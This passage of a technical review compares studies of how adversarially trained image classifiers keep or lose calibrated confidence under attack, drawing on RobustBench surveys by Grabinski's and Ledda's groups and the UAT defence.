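The straight-line argument explains how training on inputs that a network labels correctly can teach it to resist errors. An attacker who starts from a correctly labeled input can't reach a misclassified one without passing a point where the confidence is one half or less. If the network's confidence stays clearly above one half at every correctly labeled point within the budget, the attacker can't cause an error within that budget. Complete protection against underconfidence attacks would therefore include complete protection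 against misclassification, but the reverse does not hold.

In practice, training falls well short of complete protection because the search for underconfident inputs can miss the worst ones. UAT's results against misclassification therefore need the same checks as any other defence that changes the training objective. The most useful test would compare UAT with ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack, using models that are equally accurate on unaltered images.

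## Surveys of published robust models

Most of the experiments so far tested a few networks, often trained by the experimenters themselves. A survey runs one test on many networks that other people have published. The usual source is RobustBench, which Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020. It offers trained networks for download and ranks them on public leaderboards by their lowest known robust accuracy, which usually comes from AutoAttack. Each leaderboard has a fixed dataset and perturbation budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 or 4/255 for ImageNet.

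Published networks differ in many ways, which makes a survey hard to interpret. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from Peng's group has 71.1% robust accuracy, and one from Engstrom's group has 49.3%. Peng's is a very large network with redesigned blocks, while Engstrom's is a ResNet-50 trained only on the original pictures. If their confidence behaves differently under attack, the cause could be the size, the design, the data or the training loss. Developers also have little reason to submit a network designed to keep its confidence steady, because only misclassification affects its rank.

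### Pairs of robust and ordinary networks

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, removed one of these differences by matching each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The robust networks were for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The pairs still differ in more than adversarial training. Some of the robust networks were trained on extra images, but none of the ordinary CIFAR networks were. Grabinski and colleagues also trained all the ordinary CIFAR networks with the same settings, which did not suit every architecture. One large ordinary network labelled only 87.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an adversarially trained version reached 91.1%. Normally the ordinary network would be more accurate.

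The ordinary networks were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, and the robust ones were less confident in both. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right. The table gives the average calibration error the study reports for CIFAR-10.

| Networks | No attack | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

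The first figure, 0.67, cannot be the usual expected calibration error, because most of the ordinary networks label about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly and are nearly always confident. At that accuracy, an error of 0.67 would require an average confidence below 0.4. The paper's formula includes an exponent that can give most of the weight to the worst bins, so a few badly calibrated pictures may have produced these values. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the ordinary and robust networks had almost the same error, 0.22 and 0.23. Grabinski and colleagues warn that the measure is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%.

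Their results on how confidence ranks the answers are easier to interpret. The next table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart.

| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
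| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Without an attack, the ordinary networks rank their answers slightly better than the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training makes a large difference only under PGD, which reverses the ranking in the ordinary networks.

The high values for robust networks under attack are probably too favourable. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the inputs it produces lie just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. PGD was used to raise the cross-entropy, not the confidence of the wrong answers. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that users can detect attacks on robust networks by the networks' low confidence, but this works only if the attacker ignores confidence. When Stutz's group maximised confidence in a wrong class, a lenient threshold caught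 hardly any of a standard adversarially trained network's errors.

The pairs also show that low confidence does not always come from adversarial training. Two architectures had unusually low confidence whether or not they were adversarially trained. One normalises its features and final weights, and the other averages three networks.

Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks are fitted too closely to gradient attacks, because ordinary CIFAR networks did at least as well as the robust ones under Square Attack. Their ImageNet results are evidence against this, since an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 54.9% accuracy under Square Attack with a budget of 4/255, while an ordinary one kept 11.5%.

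### Measuring the range an attacker can reach

Ledda and colleagues surveyed 23 RobustBench networks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They wanted a measure that would cover many attack goals at once, so they asked how far an attacker can move the entropy of the output in either direction. They call this range the uncertainty span:

span(x) = (highest entropy within the budget) − (lowest entropy within the budget)

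For example, if an attacker can move a picture's entropy anywhere between 0.3 and 1.5, the picture's span is 1.2. A network's score is the average span over all the pictures. The survey used 8,000 test pictures from each dataset, 150 PGD steps, and budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The search optimised substitutes for entropy. To find the lowest entropy, it raised the probability of the label the network had predicted on the unaltered picture. To find the highest, it minimised the average of −log p(k) over all classes, which is lowest when all classes are equally likely. An example with three classes shows that this second objective can rank an output with lower entropy above one with higher entropy.

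| Output | Entropy | Average of −log p(k) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.500, 0.499, 0.001) | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| (0.900, 0.050, 0.050) | 0.39 | 2.03 |

A single probability near zero makes the average very large, so the search would choose the second output even though the first has much higher entropy. Any search may also miss the best point within the budget. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks can give inaccurate assessments of networks with unusually high or low confidence. The measured spans are therefore lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

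### Span and robust accuracy

The table shows eight of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, named as on RobustBench after a developer and a year.

| Network | Architecture | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Average span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.7% | 64.2% | 0.149 (unreliable) |
| Addepalli 2022 | ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 |
| Cui 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.347 |
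| Peng 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 |
| Wang 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 0.374 |
| Gowal 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.555 |
| Engstrom 2019 | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 |
| Xu 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 |

Ledda and colleagues mark the result for Kang's network as unreliable. The network's design, based on differential equations, is known to mask gradients. Even AutoAttack overestimated the network's robust accuracy, so the figure of 64.2% comes from adversarial images made on another model. A PGD search for high or low entropy would probably fail on the network too, so its small span doesn't show that its confidence is stable.

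Among the other networks, the ranking by span often differs from the ranking by robust accuracy. Addepalli's ResNet-18 has the smallest reliable span, 0.335, although its robust accuracy is only 52.5%. Xu's WideResNet has 63.9% robust accuracy and the largest span, 0.920. With 8,000 pictures, a difference this large cannot be due to chance. Ledda and colleagues describe the overall correlation as slight. Without Kang's network, the rank correlation between robust accuracy and span is about −0.44, where −1 would mean that a more robust network always had a smaller span.

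Four networks in the survey share the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, but their spans are 0.347, 0.380, 0.614 and 0.920. Spans differed much less between network sizes when the training method stayed the same. Wang's method gave 0.380 on the smaller WideResNet and 0.374 on the larger one, while Gowal's gave 0.614 and 0.555. Training, which here includes both the data and the loss, therefore seems to affect a network's span more than size does.

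An average can also hide large differences between pictures. Gowal's larger network and one from Rebuffi's group have almost the same average span, 0.555 and 0.560, but their standard deviations are 0.468 and 0.339. Under the underconfidence attack, entropies on Gowal's network clustered near 0.1 and near 1.6, because the attack hardly changed the entropy for some pictures but made the network very uncertain about others.

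### Confidence before and after the attacks

The usual calibration error doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so Ledda and colleagues kept the sign of the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, with positive values meaning underconfidence. (Their printed formula has the two terms the other way round, but their text and results follow this convention.) Summed over all bins, the signed error is roughly the accuracy minus the average confidence. Subtracting it from the accuracy therefore gives an estimate of the average confidence, which the last column of the next table lists for unaltered pictures.

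| Network | Signed error, underconfidence attack | Signed error, no attack | Signed error, overconfidence attack | Average confidence, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli 2022 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, Cui 2023 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, Peng 2023 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom 2019 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu 2023 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
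| ImageNet, Liu 2023 (ConvNeXt-L) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom 2019 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, Wong 2020 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.57 |

Without an attack, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident, the direction the two-class theorem of Ledda and colleagues predicts. The overconfidence attack made only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks overconfident, and four of the eight ImageNet networks. The researchers take this as evidence that robust networks naturally resist overconfidence attacks.

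A network can stay far from overconfident under attack simply because it starts out badly underconfident. Addepalli's network labels 86% of pictures correctly with an average confidence of only about 0.47. The overconfidence attack raises its average confidence to about 0.57, which improves its calibration. Wong's ImageNet network starts out almost perfectly calibrated by this measure. The same attack raises its average confidence from about 0.57 to 0.84 while its accuracy stays at about 56%, leaving it badly overconfident.

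The figures for the underconfidence attack probably understate the damage, because the attack may change the predicted label. If the new label is wrong, accuracy falls along with confidence, so the gap between them grows by less than the drop in confidence.

### Does a small span mean a robust network?

Temperature can change the span without changing any decision. Suppose a ten-class network gives nine classes a logit of zero, and an attacker can move the correct class's logit anywhere between 1 and 5, so the predicted label is always right. The table shows what happens when the developer divides all the logits by a temperature.

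| Temperature | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.345 | 2.229 | 1.884 |
| 2 | 1.615 | 2.288 | 0.673 |
| 10 | 2.288 | 2.302 | 0.014 |

At a temperature of 10, the network looks almost perfectly resistant because its uncertainty stays near the maximum whatever the attacker does. A very low temperature can also shrink the span, since the entropy is then close to zero except near a tie between classes. Raina and colleagues showed that miscalibration can make a network look robust by masking its gradients. Here the measure itself is misleading, so even a perfect attack would give the wrong impression.

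Judging by the survey's numbers, this seems to matter in practice. Among the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with reliable spans, the rank correlation between span and underconfidence on unaltered pictures is about −0.84, almost twice as strong as the correlation with robust accuracy. The three most underconfident networks, Addepalli's, Cui's and the smaller of Wang's, are among the five with the smallest spans. On ImageNet, the two correlations are about equal, at −0.57 and −0.55, but eight networks are too few to tell much.

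This doesn't prove that low confidence causes the small spans, since the same training methods might produce both. Recalibrating each network with a temperature before repeating the attacks would help settle this.

The number of classes also affects the span. The maximum entropy is log 10 = 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and log 1,000 = 6.91 for ImageNet. The ImageNet spans range from 1.35 to 2.27, all larger than any on CIFAR-10. As shares of the maximum, the two ranges overlap, at 20–33% for ImageNet and 15–40% for the reliable CIFAR-10 results. Dividing by the maximum does not fully correct for the number of classes, because a two-way tie has an entropy of 0.69 on either dataset, which is 30% of the maximum on CIFAR-10 but 10% on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks also had half the budget of the CIFAR-10 attacks. Spans are therefore safer to compare within a dataset than between datasets.

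### Making unfamiliar pictures look familiar

A test based on the order of the entropies depends much less on temperature. Ledda and colleagues ran one on six of the CIFAR-10 networks. They mixed the 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 800 pictures that belong to none of the ten classes, and asked how well entropy could separate the two groups. The outsiders were either handwritten digits from MNIST or pictures from ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. The attacker tried to hide the outsiders by making the network confident about them. (The caption of the results calls this an underconfidence attack, but that would make the outsiders easier to spot.)

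The next table shows how often a random outsider has higher entropy than a random CIFAR-10 picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Network (average span) | CIFAR-100 classes, no attack | CIFAR-100 classes, budget 8/255 | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui 2023 (0.347) | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
| Wang 2023, larger (0.374) | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| Wang 2023, smaller (0.380) | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
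| Gowal 2021, larger (0.555) | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| Rebuffi 2021 (0.560) | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| Xu 2023 (0.920) | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

On the CIFAR-100 classes, the first five networks lose about the same amount, although their spans range from 0.347 to 0.560. A smaller span gives them no clear advantage when only the order matters, which fits the explanation that their small spans partly reflect low confidence.

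Xu's network, which has the largest span, does worst on the CIFAR-100 classes. Its result of 0.348 means the attacked outsiders usually look more familiar to it than real CIFAR-10 pictures do. A system that accepted 95% of the real pictures would also accept every attacked outsider. But the network does best on MNIST, with and without the attack, so the average span on ordinary test pictures does not predict how a network will handle every kind of outsider.

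Ledda and colleagues point out that undefended networks can fail this kind of test completely. In their earlier work, a small perturbation made such networks more certain about out-of-distribution inputs than about any in-distribution image. Five of the six robust networks avoided this failure, but the two groups still became much harder to separate.

### The missing baseline

All 23 classifiers in the survey are robust networks, so the survey can compare them with each other but cannot measure how much adversarial training reduces the span. The final version of the paper adds one comparison with an undefended network, on semantic segmentation (labeling every pixel of an image).

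Ledda and colleagues attacked two segmentation networks on Pascal-VOC, a photo dataset with 21 classes including the background. They used 100 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, and averaged the entropy over each picture's pixels. The undefended network had an average span of 2.64, out of a maximum of 3.04. The attacker could lower its entropy to about zero in some searches and raise it above 2.5 on almost every picture. The adversarially trained network had a span of 0.25.

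This is the paper's best evidence that adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates. But the two networks have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Low confidence could also explain part of the small span, although confidence would have to be extremely low to explain a tenfold difference alone.

One attack, designed to lower uncertainty by making every pixel take the same label, worked badly on the robust network. If it couldn't change the labels, it raised the network's uncertainty instead. Used alone, it would have made the robust network look better than it was, so the researchers combined it with an attack that strengthens the labels already predicted.

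### Two opposite conclusions

Ledda and colleagues conclude that developers can rely on existing robust networks and do not need a special defence against attacks on uncertainty. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to underconfidence attacks and propose UAT as a defence.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem, because "robust" and "vulnerable" depend on the baseline. A network can be much harder to attack than an undefended one and still be vulnerable enough that a better defence would help. The segmentation test supports the first claim, and so do the calibration attacks of Obadinma and colleagues, which did less damage to a vision transformer after even light adversarial training.

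The robust accuracies in the survey are enough to support the second claim without a new attack. An attacker who can change a correct label can also leave the label unchanged and lower the confidence to about one half. Attacks reduce the accuracy of Peng's network, the most robust in the survey, from 93.3% to 71.1%, so an attacker can lower the confidence in this way on at least 22% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The share is at least 19% for each of the 23 networks.

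The attacks also differ. Ledda and colleagues used one objective to raise entropy and allowed the label to change, whereas Martínez-Martínez and colleagues required the label to stay the same and used searches that were usually stronger than earlier ones. Such searches would probably widen the spans in the survey. But some of the survey's high entropies may come from images whose label had changed, which an attacker who must keep the label could not use.

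The same network can seem robust under one budget and vulnerable under a larger one, since every network fails if the attacker may change the picture enough. The survey's budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, less than two thirds of the 12.8/255 that Obadinma and colleagues allowed in their calibration attacks. Claims of robustness and vulnerability therefore contradict each other only if they concern the same budget.

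An average span can also look small while many pictures are badly affected. Suppose an attacker can raise the entropy from 0.1 to 1.6 on a quarter of the pictures and cannot change it on the rest. The average span is 0.375, close to that of Peng's network, yet a system that sends uncertain cases to a person would have to send a quarter of its pictures. Ledda and colleagues also report the average squared span, which gives such pictures more weight.

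Both papers can therefore be right that adversarial training helps and that it leaves networks vulnerable, but they contradict each other on whether a special defence is worthwhile. The survey offers little evidence on this because it did not test one. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did, and on CIFAR-10 their method was the most robust against every underconfidence attack they tried. This favours a special defence, but the result comes from the method's developers and covers one dataset. Another special defence, the calibration attack training of Obadinma and colleagues, did worse than ordinary adversarial training, so training on attacks against confidence does not automatically protect confidence.

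Much of the material for a better comparison already exists. Grabinski and colleagues released their ordinary CIFAR networks, including a counterpart to Engstrom's ResNet-50, which is also in the survey. A researcher could calibrate both networks with temperature scaling, attack them within the same budget while keeping the labels fixed, and compare how many correct predictions become low-confidence. Adding a UAT network of the same architecture would also test the special defence.
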